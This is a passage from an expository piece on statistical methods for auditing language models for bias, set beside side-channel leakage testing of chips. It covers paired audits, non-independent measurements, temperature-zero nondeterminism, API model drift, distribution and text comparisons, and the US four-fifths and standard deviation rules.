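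The rewriting itself could also change how qualified a candidate appears. Yashwant and colleagues propose to check for this by measuring how far the score moves between the baseline and the variant, but they use the same measurement to look for bias. A large change could therefore mean either that the scoring model penalised the person's identity or that the rewritten résumé was weaker. Comparing the two texts directly would be better evidence that the qualifications are the same.

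Yashwant and colleagues present these figures as a worked example, not as findings about a system in use. They also say the results come from a single run and might not hold up in a repeat.

### When the auditor cannot set the attribute

Changing only a name or a label leaves out how race or sex affects the rest of a person's application. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 100 papers, distinguishes two standards. Causal fairness requires the output to stay the same when the tester changes only the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness requires it to stay the same when the tester also changes everything the attribute would have affected, which for a job applicant might include their schools or neighbourhood.

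Paired audits test causal fairness. Chen and colleagues note that this is easier to put into practice than counterfactual fairness, which requires knowing how the attribute affects other characteristics, something auditors seldom know.

Another option is to study real users, whose characteristics occur in realistic combinations. The tool in *FairTest* takes records of users and the outputs they received, then looks for associations between the outputs and protected attributes. The paper gives the example of Staples, an office retailer whose website often offered discounts to customers who lived within about 20 miles of a competitor's store. Low-income customers tended to live farther from these stores, so they were more likely to pay full price.

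A paired audit could easily miss this. If an auditor created two customers at the same address, one rich and one poor, both would see the same price. The difference appears only when the data reflect where rich and poor people live.

To illustrate this, the researchers applied a similar pricing rule to simulated customers based on US census data. Nationwide, 6% of both lower-income and higher-income customers paid the higher price. Among White people in California, however, 8% of those with lower incomes paid it, compared with 4% of those with higher incomes. The tool searches for such subgroups by repeatedly splitting users by characteristics such as state and race. It then checks the results on data it did not use in the search, to guard against chance findings.

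The disadvantage of using real records is that the groups may differ in many ways at once. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are a famous example. In the half of the data that the tool used for testing, 32% of women and 48% of men were admitted. But women and men had applied to different departments, some of which were much harder to get into. When applicants were compared within departments, the overall difference was no longer significant. The only department with a significant gap admitted 85% of women and 63% of men.

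TVLA's specific tests also sort data after collecting it, but they don't have this problem. Their inputs are statistically random, so traces in which a bit is 1 should differ from those in which it is 0 only in ways related to that bit. People aren't assigned to departments or neighbourhoods at random, so the developer who uses the tool has to name an explanatory attribute, such as the department, and the tool then compares people who share it. This works only if the developer has thought of the right attribute and has data on it.

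An attribute that explains a difference may not justify it. Distance from a competitor's store explains the Staples prices in much the same statistical sense as department explains the Berkeley admissions. Staples could defend its discounts as ordinary competition, but low-income customers would still pay more.

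## When do a model's answers count as independent measurements?

The formula for t treats every measurement as new evidence. In the earlier example, 1,000 measurements in each group gave a t of about 2.2, and 5,000 gave 5.0. Suppose a laboratory took only 1,000 in each group but entered each one five times. The averages and standard deviations would stay the same, but the formula would use 5,000 as the number of measurements in each group. This would raise t to 5.0, and the chip would fail without any new evidence.

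An auditor can make nearly the same mistake by asking a model one question many times, or by asking many questions that share a job posting or a name. The formula assumes that measurements are independent, meaning that knowing how far one is from the average doesn't help predict the others.

### Repeating a trace and repeating a question

A chip's power use includes electrical noise that differs on every run, even with the same key and input. Each new trace of the fixed input therefore adds information about the average power use.

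A language model has no comparable noise unless someone adds it. At a temperature of zero, 1,000 identical requests may return 1,000 identical answers, which together give no more information than one. The variation has to come from the cases, names and prompts, and the conclusion applies only to the kinds sampled. The 24,024 pairs in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues all came from entry-level US jobs and used one set of instructions, so another 24,024 of the same kind would reveal little about senior jobs or differently worded instructions.

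At a higher temperature, repeated answers add information, but only about that prompt. Miller (2024) calculates how much this can help in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies from question to question, with all values between 0 and 1 equally common. With one answer per question, the variance of the scores is 1/4. Differences between questions account for 1/12 of this, and the randomness of single answers for the other 1/6. Averaging six answers to each question cuts the total to 1/9, but no number of repeats can bring it below 1/12, and going lower takes more questions.

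Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce the total variance in Miller's example. The model then always answers a question correctly if its chance of doing so was above one half, and always gets it wrong if the chance was below one half. This removes the randomness of single answers but triples the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, though an auditor may have good reason to test a hiring tool at zero if employers run it that way.

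Temperature zero also hides biases that don't change the model's most likely answer. A name that lowers the chance of a "yes" from 51% to 49% changes the answer, but a larger drop from 90% to 80% does not.

### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

In practice, identical requests at temperature zero sometimes get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which the company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

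The cause was the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines used software that kept the order the same for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software was slower. In a separate test, the faster of two such versions took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

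*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini but 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models were in the hiring audit, where the rates were probably lower because a one-word answer has fewer places to diverge than a longer text.

Close decisions are the most likely to vary between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a token's probability fluctuated most from run to run when it was between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when it was near 0 or 1. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that answers at temperature zero vary only on the few items where a model's top two options are nearly tied.

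Gao and colleagues treated answers at temperature zero as deterministic, but they ran the models on outside hosting services, so server load may have caused some of their discordant pairs. If those pairs favoured each group equally often, they made the audit noisier without creating a gap between the groups.

### Questions that share a source

Different questions can also partly repeat one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics test whose problems are variants of a limited number of templates. A model's score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true score 95% of the time, contained it only 51% of the time.

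Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are copies. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7 for ten problems per template. The 100 problems were therefore worth about 13 independent ones. (The formula implies that the standard deviation should grow by a factor of 2.8. It grew by 3.5, because 100 templates were a large share of the 250 available, which made the first figure unusually small.)

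The loss of precision depends heavily on the test. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another such test.

The hiring audit had four pairs for each job posting, so the pairs could have had the same problem. Gao and colleagues dealt with it in two ways, the first of which was a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from the original 6,006, allowing repeats, and kept all four pairs for each posting drawn. They calculated the gap in this sample, repeated the process 2,000 times, and took the range of the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points, the range was 1.82 to 2.43.

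The second way was to average the four differences for each posting and calculate a t-statistic from the 6,006 averages. This test has 6,005 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of postings, because estimating the overall average uses up one.

The correction made almost no difference. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard formula, which treats the 24,024 pairs as independent, also gives a range of 1.82 to 2.43. This is probably because subtracting one answer from the other within a pair removes most of what the four pairs share, such as how demanding the job is.

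However, neither method accounts for the same names recurring across postings. A model's unusual response to one name could therefore affect many pairs.

### Counting calls or counting names

Whether a result is significant can depend on whether we count calls or names as independent measurements. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models how much to invest in a startup, keeping the pitch the same and varying the founder's name and university. The model assessed each of 216 founder profiles 25 times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes 5,400 calls. But the profiles used only 36 names, six for each of six origins.

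Facchini ran this audit on GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, then tested whether nine effects had changed. The table shows the four whose change was significant when every call counted as independent. The effects are standardised, and the p-values are corrected for the nine tests.

| Comparison | Effect in 2025 | Effect in 2026 | p-value, by call | p-value, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
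| Elite v other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| French v White American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | < 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Chinese v US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British v US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

None of the four effects was significant when the test grouped the calls by name. A joint test of all nine effects, grouped the same way, was significant (p = 0.005). The overall pattern had therefore changed, but Facchini could not tell which effects were responsible.

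The right count depends on the question. The 900 calls per run with French names are good evidence about how GPT-4.1 treated those six names. They are much weaker evidence about French names in general, because six other names might have given a different result. Treating a sample of items as if it were all the items of interest is a mistake that experimental psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026).

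More calls with the same pitch also can't show how much the result depends on the pitch. When Facchini later tried six pitches on six models, the advantage of an elite university varied between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 in five of the models.

### Two experiments on a live advertising system

Independent measurements are even harder to get from a system that remembers its users. Tschantz and colleagues, who proved that a test for a causal effect is also a test for an information leak, faced this problem when they studied Google's advertisements.

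In their first experiment, an automated browser visited websites about cars and then collected advertisements from the Times of India site. In half the rounds, chosen at random, seven other browsers collected advertisements at the same time. They ran the experiment four times and counted the different advertisements that the main browser received:

| Rounds | Alone | With seven others |
|---|---|---|
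| 10 | 37 | 25 |
| 10 | 46 | 33 |
| 20 | 58 | 47 |
| 20 | 57 | 52 |

The main browser saw less variety every time it ran alongside other browsers than when it ran alone, so what one browser received seemed to depend on what the others were doing. Tschantz and colleagues report that the effect was statistically significant in one of their later experiments, but their argument does not depend on that result. They argue that anyone using a statistical method that assumes browsers don't affect one another has to justify that assumption.

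In the second experiment, two browsers each reloaded a Chicago Tribune page 200 times, once a minute. A browser would get certain kinds of advertisements for a while, then switch to others, possibly because Google was moving users between pools of advertisements. Consecutive page loads were therefore likely to resemble each other, so 200 loads provided far less information than 200 independent measurements would have.

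### Permutation tests and exchangeability

Tschantz and colleagues concluded that the browser, not the individual advertisement, should be the unit of observation, meaning the thing that counts as one measurement. They also wanted a test that would work even if browsers affected one another and nobody knew how Google chose its advertisements. They recommended the permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those obtained by reshuffling the group labels:

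p = (1/n!) Σ I[s(y) ≤ s(π(y))]

Here y is the list of results, one for each of the n browsers, and s is any measure of the difference between the groups, such as one average minus the other. Each π is a way of reordering the list, and the sum covers all n! of them. I equals 1 if the reordered list gives a difference at least as large as the original, and 0 otherwise. The p-value is therefore the share of reorderings for which I equals 1.

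Tschantz and colleagues sent five browsers to websites about cars and left five idle, then counted the car advertisements that each group received. There are 252 ways to split ten browsers into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. The result was significant at the 5% level in 18 of 20 runs of the experiment, and the p-value was usually 1/252. An earlier study of Google's advertisements by other researchers compared only three browsers, which can be ordered in six ways, so its p-value could not have been lower than 1/6, or about 0.17.

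The test requires the browsers to be exchangeable, but they don't have to be independent. Exchangeable means that if the treatment has no effect, every way of dividing the results between the two groups is equally likely. Assigning browsers to groups at random achieves this, as long as the experiment introduces no other systematic difference. To avoid such a difference, the control browsers sat idle while the others visited car websites, so that both groups then collected advertisements at the same time.

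Tschantz and colleagues also showed that treating the wrong unit as independent can produce false positives. They repeated the car experiment without sending any browser to a car website, so there was no effect to find. The permutation test on car advertisements gave one significant result in 20 runs, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. A χ² test that counted each advertisement as independent gave 12 significant results.

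### When the model changes during the audit

TVLA interleaves its two groups of traces so that drift affects both about equally. An auditor can do the same by sending the two versions of a case one after the other. But a provider can replace a model halfway through an audit, whereas the chip in a laboratory test stays the same. Interleaving would still keep the comparison fair, but the result would be an average over two models. A provider might also cache answers, so a repeated request could return a stored copy instead of a new measurement.

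Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often deployed models change. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded each service's probabilities for the next token. These probabilities fluctuated even when nothing seemed to have changed, so the researchers looked for shifts far larger than a service's usual fluctuation. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public.

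That is 0.86 changes per service per year, or about a 0.2% chance of a change on any given day. A change is therefore unlikely during a one-day audit but quite likely within a year. The rate varied by provider, however, from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. No provider confirmed a change. Two of those that Chauvin and colleagues contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

Results can also shift without a known update. Facchini audited Claude Fable 5.1 twice in five weeks with the same settings, and the advantage of an elite university rose from 0.71 to 0.88. This change was significant even when counted by name. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage seemed to grow from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second, though this was not significant after correction. Facchini made the calls in blocks, not in random order, and always ran the six pitches in the same sequence,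 so some apparent differences between pitches could be drift.

The model named in a request may not be the one that answers. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but nothing in the responses showed the switch.

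## Which differences does a comparison of averages miss?

Welch's t-test compares two averages, so it can't detect a difference that leaves the averages equal. Suppose a hiring tool scores candidates from 0 to 100, and gives every man 60, half the women 40 and the other half 80. Both groups average 60, so t will tend to stay near zero however many candidates an auditor tests. But if an employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, half the women and none of the men get an interview. If the cut-off is 50, all the men and only half the women get one.

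Two groups' scores, power measurements or texts can differ even when their averages match. This can't happen with yes-or-no decisions, because a group's rate of "yes" answers determines its whole distribution.

### Higher-order t-tests

Masking is designed to create this pattern. Standaert's example used four shares, processed at the same time, on a chip whose power use depends on how many of them are 1s. With only two shares, a secret of 0 produces either no 1s or two, equally often, and a secret of 1 always produces exactly one. The average number of 1s is one in both cases, but the measurements vary more when the secret is 0.

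Here the laboratory only has to subtract the average from the measurements and square the results, instead of raising them to the fourth power. Without noise, the squares are always 1 when the secret is 0 and always 0 when the secret is 1, so an ordinary t-test on them detects the difference. Engineers call this a second-order t-test.

With three shares, the spread matches too. A secret of 0 produces no 1s a quarter of the time and two 1s otherwise, while a secret of 1 produces three 1s a quarter of the time and one otherwise. The two distributions have the same average, 1.5, and the same standard deviation, but they are mirror images. The laboratory has to cube the measurements to tell the two cases apart, because squaring doesn't separate them.

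Schneider and Moradi worked out how to run such tests efficiently at any order, and used them to find leaks in supposedly secure designs. The main drawback is that the tests need a lot of data, because higher powers also magnify the noise. In *Leakage Detection with the χ2-Test* (2018), Moradi, Richter and colleagues note that detecting a leak this way could take millions of traces if the chip uses more than eight shares.

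If the chip handles the shares at different moments, no single point in the trace contains the leak. The laboratory then has to multiply measurements from several points, often without knowing which ones, and test each combination separately. Bronchain and colleagues give a formula by which a trace of 1,000 points has 500,500 combinations of two points and about 167 million combinations of three.

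### Comparing whole histograms

A higher-order t-test checks one feature of the distribution at a time, so it can miss a leak that is spread thinly over several. Moradi and colleagues proposed using Pearson's χ² test as well, which compares the two groups' histograms. The laboratory sorts the measurements into bins and counts how many from each group fall into each bin. In their worked example, the counts are:

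| | Bin 0 | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 24 | 59 | 28 | 9 | 120 |
| Second group | 23 | 57 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

If the groups had the same distribution, each would have its proportional share of every bin. Bin 0 holds 47 of the 220 measurements, so the first group should have about 120 × 47/220 = 25.6 of them. The test adds up the gaps between the observed and expected counts:

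χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Here χ² is 8.64. With two groups and four bins, the test has three degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.035.

Almost all of that total comes from bin 3, where the expected counts are only 4.9 and 4.1. The test is unreliable when expected counts are that small, and a common remedy is to merge the bin with its neighbour. Merging bins 2 and 3 lowers χ² to about 3.3 and raises the p-value to about 0.19. The result is significant at the 5% level with four bins but not with three.

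Whether the χ² test needs fewer measurements than the t-test depends on the chip. Moradi and colleagues simulated a chip that processes all its shares at once, with moderate noise. The t-test was clearly better with one or two shares, and the χ² test with four. Less noise also favoured the χ² test. When the shares leaked at different moments, the t-test was better unless there was very little noise.

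Moradi and colleagues also measured a real chip running PRESENT, a lightweight cipher, with three shares. An ordinary t-test on 5 million traces detected no leak. The third-order t-test and the χ² test both detected one within about 200,000 traces, and with all 5 million the p-values were about 10⁻⁴⁰ for the t-test and 10⁻⁶⁸ for the χ² test. They recommend running both kinds of test. If the χ² test detects a leak with fewer traces than the t-test, the chip may have too little noise for its masking to work, or its circuits may be accidentally combining the shares.

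### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

Another approach is to train a neural network to detect whatever differences it can. In *DL-LA*, Moos, Wegener and Moradi (2021) trained networks on traces labelled by which of two fixed inputs the chip was processing, then tested them on new traces without labels. If a network identifies the input more often than chance, the traces must contain information about it. AdFisher used the same logic to test Google's advertisements.

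The network does not have to be very accurate. With 10,000 new traces, guessing would get about 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50. A network that got 5,250 right would be five standard deviations above that average, and guessing would do at least that well only about once in 3.5 million experiments.

The network can combine any number of points and work with traces that don't line up. It also gives one result for the whole trace, so the number of points no longer affects the risk of a false positive. Moos and colleagues compared the method with the t-test and the χ² test in nine case studies on three kinds of hardware. In every case, it either needed fewer traces or gave a more confident result. In one, the network succeeded with half the traces, while both other tests failed with all of them. However, these counts include only the traces used for training, and the method needs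 more to check the result.

Moos and colleagues say they do not claim that their method is better in general or that it misses fewer leaks. A network that works well on one device may fail on another, so poor accuracy could mean either that there is no leak or that the tester chose the wrong network. Trying several networks would help, but each attempt is another chance of a false positive.

Bronchain and colleagues used Hotelling's T², a standard test that still compares averages, but at many points jointly, so it can detect a leak too weak to show up at any single point. They compared several tests of this kind and found that none was best in every situation.

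### Leakage from a chip running a neural network

In March 2026, Mikulec and colleagues applied leakage assessment to a chip running part of a neural network. They compared TVLA with the Anderson–Darling test, which checks for any difference between two distributions without requiring bins.

The test ranks all the measurements from both groups together, from lowest to highest. It then goes up the ranking and keeps track of how far one group is ahead of the other. For n measurements in each group, the formula simplifies to:

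A² = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (i(2n − i))

Of the lowest i measurements, aᵢ come from one group and bᵢ from the other, and i runs from 1 to 2n − 1. The denominator is smallest near the two ends of the ranking, so differences there get more weight.

Suppose each group has four measurements. If the groups alternate in the ranking, A² is about 0.42. If one group has the two lowest and the two highest values, A² is about 1.09, even though the averages may be equal. If one group has the four lowest values, A² is about 3.15.

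To make the comparison fair, Mikulec and colleagues chose a threshold for A² with the same false positive rate as a t threshold of 4.5. No simple formula gives this threshold, so they approximated the distribution of A² with a curve that has the same average, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). This gave a threshold of 11.18.

The network recognises handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels. The chip, a small microcontroller, ran only one of the network's neurons, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. To protect against leaks, the chip did the 784 multiplications in a new random order each time. This makes a leak harder to find because a given pixel's multiplication rarely happens at the same point in two runs.

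The researchers changed the brightness of the first pixel and kept the other 783 the same. In two fixed-versus-fixed settings, the pixel had one value in the first group and another in the second. In two fixed-versus-random settings, it had a fixed value in the first group and varied at random in the second. They recorded 25,000 traces for each group, alternating between the groups to counter drift, and analysed 108,300 points in each trace.

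From about 20,000 traces per group, A² stayed above its threshold in these settings, while t was generally close to 4.5. In the fixed-versus-random setting that the paper shows in detail, with all 25,000 traces per group, t never reached 4.5, but A² crossed its threshold at three points.

Those three points are weaker evidence than they may seem. At TVLA's false positive rate, a chip with no leak would produce about 0.7 crossings on average over 108,300 points. If the points were independent, it would produce three or more about 4% of the time. The pattern over all four settings is more convincing, although the result comes from one neuron on one kind of chip.

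Mikulec and colleagues also tried the χ² test with between 5 and 50 bins. The number of bins that most often gave the strongest result ranged from 10 to 50, depending on the setting and on how they drew the bin boundaries. A tester would have to choose the number in advance, or try several and correct for multiple testing.

This experiment tested the hardware's emissions, not the model's answers. The chip calculated a single neuron and never classified a digit. The test showed that power use depends on a pixel's brightness, which matters to someone who wants to keep the network's inputs or weights secret but has no bearing on whether a model treats people differently. A hiring model could run on a perfectly shielded chip and still prefer one group of names.

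### Comparing texts

Texts have no natural average, so an auditor who wants to compare them first has to turn them into numbers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a way to test whether a change to a prompt changes the answers:

1. Collect several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed one.
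2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers to the changed prompt.
3. Measure the difference between these two sets of similarities. This is the effect size, ω. The researchers mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum.
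4. Use a permutation test to get a p-value.

The first set of similarities shows how much the answers vary when the prompt is unchanged. If changing the prompt has no effect, the second set should look much the same.

The permutation test reshuffles the answers, not the similarities between them. With 20 answers to each prompt, there are 190 similarities within the original group and 400 between the groups, but they all come from the same 40 answers. Treating the similarities as independent measurements would greatly overstate the evidence.

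In the first experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected the answers to stay about the same for four medical roles and to change for four others: a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for a machine learning conference.

GPT-4's answers changed significantly for two of the non-medical roles and GPT-3.5's for three, but neither model's answers changed significantly for any medical role. Most of the smaller models didn't follow this pattern, and Gemma-2-9B's answers changed for three medical roles and no non-medical ones. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, had the same totals as GPT-3.5.

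The effect sizes (ω) are hard to interpret without the p-values, because a small sample of answers gives an ω above zero even if the prompt makes no difference. For GPT-4, ω was between 0.20 and 0.25 for the medical roles, where the test found no significant change, and 0.28 for the reviewer, where it found one.

The second experiment is closer to a bias audit. The models gave advice about heart disease to patients described by age, cholesterol, ethnicity and other details. A good model would change its advice in response to relevant changes, such as a cholesterol level that put the patient in a different risk category, but not irrelevant ones, such as a different name. Phi-3 was the best model if the researchers would accept a response to an irrelevant change 1% of the time, and Mistral-7B was the best if they would accept one 5% of the time.

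Rauba and colleagues use "false positive" for a model's response to an irrelevant change, whereas in TVLA it means that the test reports a difference that does not exist. If a model really does give different advice to patients with different names, a test that detects the difference is correct, and the problem is in the model.

The method can also compare two models on the same prompt. When GPT-4 was the reference, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 gave significantly different answers.

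### How much depends on the embedding

Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment on roles with three other embedding models. The table shows ω for five of the eight roles, with an asterisk where the change was significant at the 5% level. The figures for Ada, the embedding in the main experiment, are the same as those for GPT-3.5.

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
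| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.03* | 0.03* | 0.02* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

None of the four medical roles made a significant difference with the Ada embedding, but all four did with each of the other embeddings. The finding that GPT-3.5 gives the same answer whichever medical role it plays therefore depends on which embedding is used.

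Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern is similar across embeddings, with the largest effects for the child and the comedian. This is true of the three alternatives to Ada, but with Ada the comedian has the fourth-largest effect. The three alternatives also give the medical roles much smaller effects than the comedian or the child, so an auditor who looked at effect sizes as well as p-values might still reach a similar conclusion with any of them.

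The result also depends on the measure used and the length of the prompt. Every role produced a significant change under three versions of a measure called energy distance, but the medical roles did not under the Jensen–Shannon divergence and two other measures. With prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect.

TVLA requires fewer choices about how to represent outputs as numbers, because power use is already a number. For text, the null hypothesis is that the two prompts produce the same distribution of answers, but the test can only detect differences that the embedding preserves. The test would miss that a model was curt with one group of patients if the embedding didn't capture tone, and it might detect differences that no patient would notice if the embedding were very sensitive to wording.

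### Recovering a protected attribute from the output

A trained classifier can also search text for signs of a protected attribute. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) tested this on German résumés written by language models.

The researchers took 30 real profiles from a job-matching company, with no names or other personal details, and combined each with 40 names, split evenly between male and female and between German and Turkish. Each model wrote a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. The researchers then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with a shared form, so the words for a male and a female consultant, for example, became the same. They trained a simple classifier on the remaining words and tested it on résumés from profiles it had not seen.

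| Model | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier could usually identify the gender, but it did little or no better than chance on ethnicity.

A few words were enough to distinguish résumés for women from résumés for men. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. GPT-4o-mini preferred the gendered equivalent for men. It probably wrote *Fachmann* ("specialist", literally "specialist man") for men and chose the neutral word over the less common *Fachfrau* for women. Replacing *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* with a shared form did not remove the difference, because the models had already used *Fachkraft* at different rates for women and men.

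The researchers assigned the names and kept the profiles the same, so the result is good evidence that the name caused the difference in wording. But they used the same 40 names to train and test the classifier, so the experiment does not show how well it would work with new names. Leininger and colleagues also warn that being able to recover gender from the text is not evidence of discriminatory hiring. An employer's software might respond to the word *Fachkraft* or ignore it.

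Being able to recover an attribute from a model's outputs is much weaker evidence of a causal effect if nobody assigned the attribute. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B summarise the hospital stays of real patients, then trained a classifier to guess each patient's recorded race from the summary. The classifier was right 30.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common groups. Telling the model to stay neutral and avoid cues about race made no difference.

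A difference between the groups' summaries doesn't show that the model treats patients differently because of their race. Patients from different groups may have different illnesses or treatments, and an accurate summary would include them. Finding a causal effect would take a paired audit of the patients' notes.

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the model to hide race in its internal representation of the notes. The most heavily trained version lowered the classifier's accuracy to 20.4%, but its summaries no longer shared any clinical concepts with the reference summaries. The training may have broken the model, but the result still shows that race can be hard to recover from an output because the output is useless, as well as because it is fair.

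Some studies instead measure what a model can infer from its input. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), nine models identified the target group from résumés without names in about 76% of cases. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that models could infer gender and ethnicity from details such as languages and leisure activities. These studies show that the information is available to a model, but not that the model uses it in its decisions.

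Even when an experiment establishes a causal effect, a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the effect matters. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, and the evidence was overwhelming. But someone guessing race from a single decision, "White" after a "yes" and "Black" after a "no", would be right only 51.1% of the time. A classifier could identify gender from Gemini's résumés 87.7% of the time, but mostly from the choice between words that mean nearly the same thing.

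## What thresholds do bias audits use, and how do they compare with 4.5?

TVLA uses the same threshold for almost every device, but bias audits have no common standard. Some auditors use a conventional p-value threshold, usually 0.05, and others correct it for the number of comparisons. Some choose a tolerance, the largest difference between groups they will accept. US employment law has two more rules of thumb, one based on the ratio of the groups' selection rates and the other on standard deviations.

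A p-value or a number of standard deviations converts directly to TVLA's scale, because in a large sample t behaves like a count of standard deviations from zero:

| Threshold | Equivalent t | False positive rate for one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 1.96 | 5% |
| Two standard deviations | 2.00 | 4.6% |
| p below 0.05, corrected for 14 comparisons | 2.91 | 0.36% |
| Three standard deviations | 3.00 | 0.27% |
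| p below 0.05, corrected for 190 comparisons | 3.65 | 0.026% |
| TVLA | 4.50 | 0.0007% |

A tolerance or a ratio doesn't correspond to a fixed t-value, because it limits the size of a difference and not the strength of the evidence for it.

### The four-fifths rule and the standard deviation rule

Suppose an employer selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The women's rate is 0.7 times the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies would generally take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure puts women at a disadvantage. The employer could still defend the procedure by showing that it was job-related and necessary for the business.

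The four-fifths rule doesn't account for sample size. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the rule, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. If another employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, but t is about 7, above the 4.5 threshold.

The standard deviation rule depends on sample size. In Castaneda v. Partida, a 1977 case about the selection of grand juries, the US Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations between the expected and actual numbers would make random selection doubtful. Courts have since used this rule in employment cases. With enough applicants, even a trivial difference will exceed three standard deviations, which is the opposite of the four-fifths rule's weakness.

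The two rules can disagree about the same AI model. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo said "yes" to about 92% of White-named candidates and 90% of Black-named ones. The ratio is 0.98, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the gap is more than 13 standard deviations from zero. In an older field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, which Gao and colleagues cite, the gap was 3.2 points, but employers called back so few people that White-named candidates got 50% more callbacks, a ratio of 0.67.

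Only one result in the hiring audit falls below the four-fifths threshold. Claude 3 Haiku's answer was "yes" for about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79. Comparing the audit's results with the four-fifths rule is illustrative, because the rule was written for an employer's real applicants, not matched pairs of invented ones.

### What is still in force

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The US government is now withdrawing them. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective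 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited.

The EEOC's plans matter more to private employers. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind its part of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The agency had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the agenda. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that an agenda is a statement of intent and does not change the law.

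If the Guidelines were withdrawn, the Civil Rights Act would still restrict hiring practices that disadvantage a group without being necessary for the job. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair and a critic of the current administration's approach, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this part of the Act covers AI hiring tools. The standard deviation rule does not depend on the Guidelines either, because it comes from court decisions.

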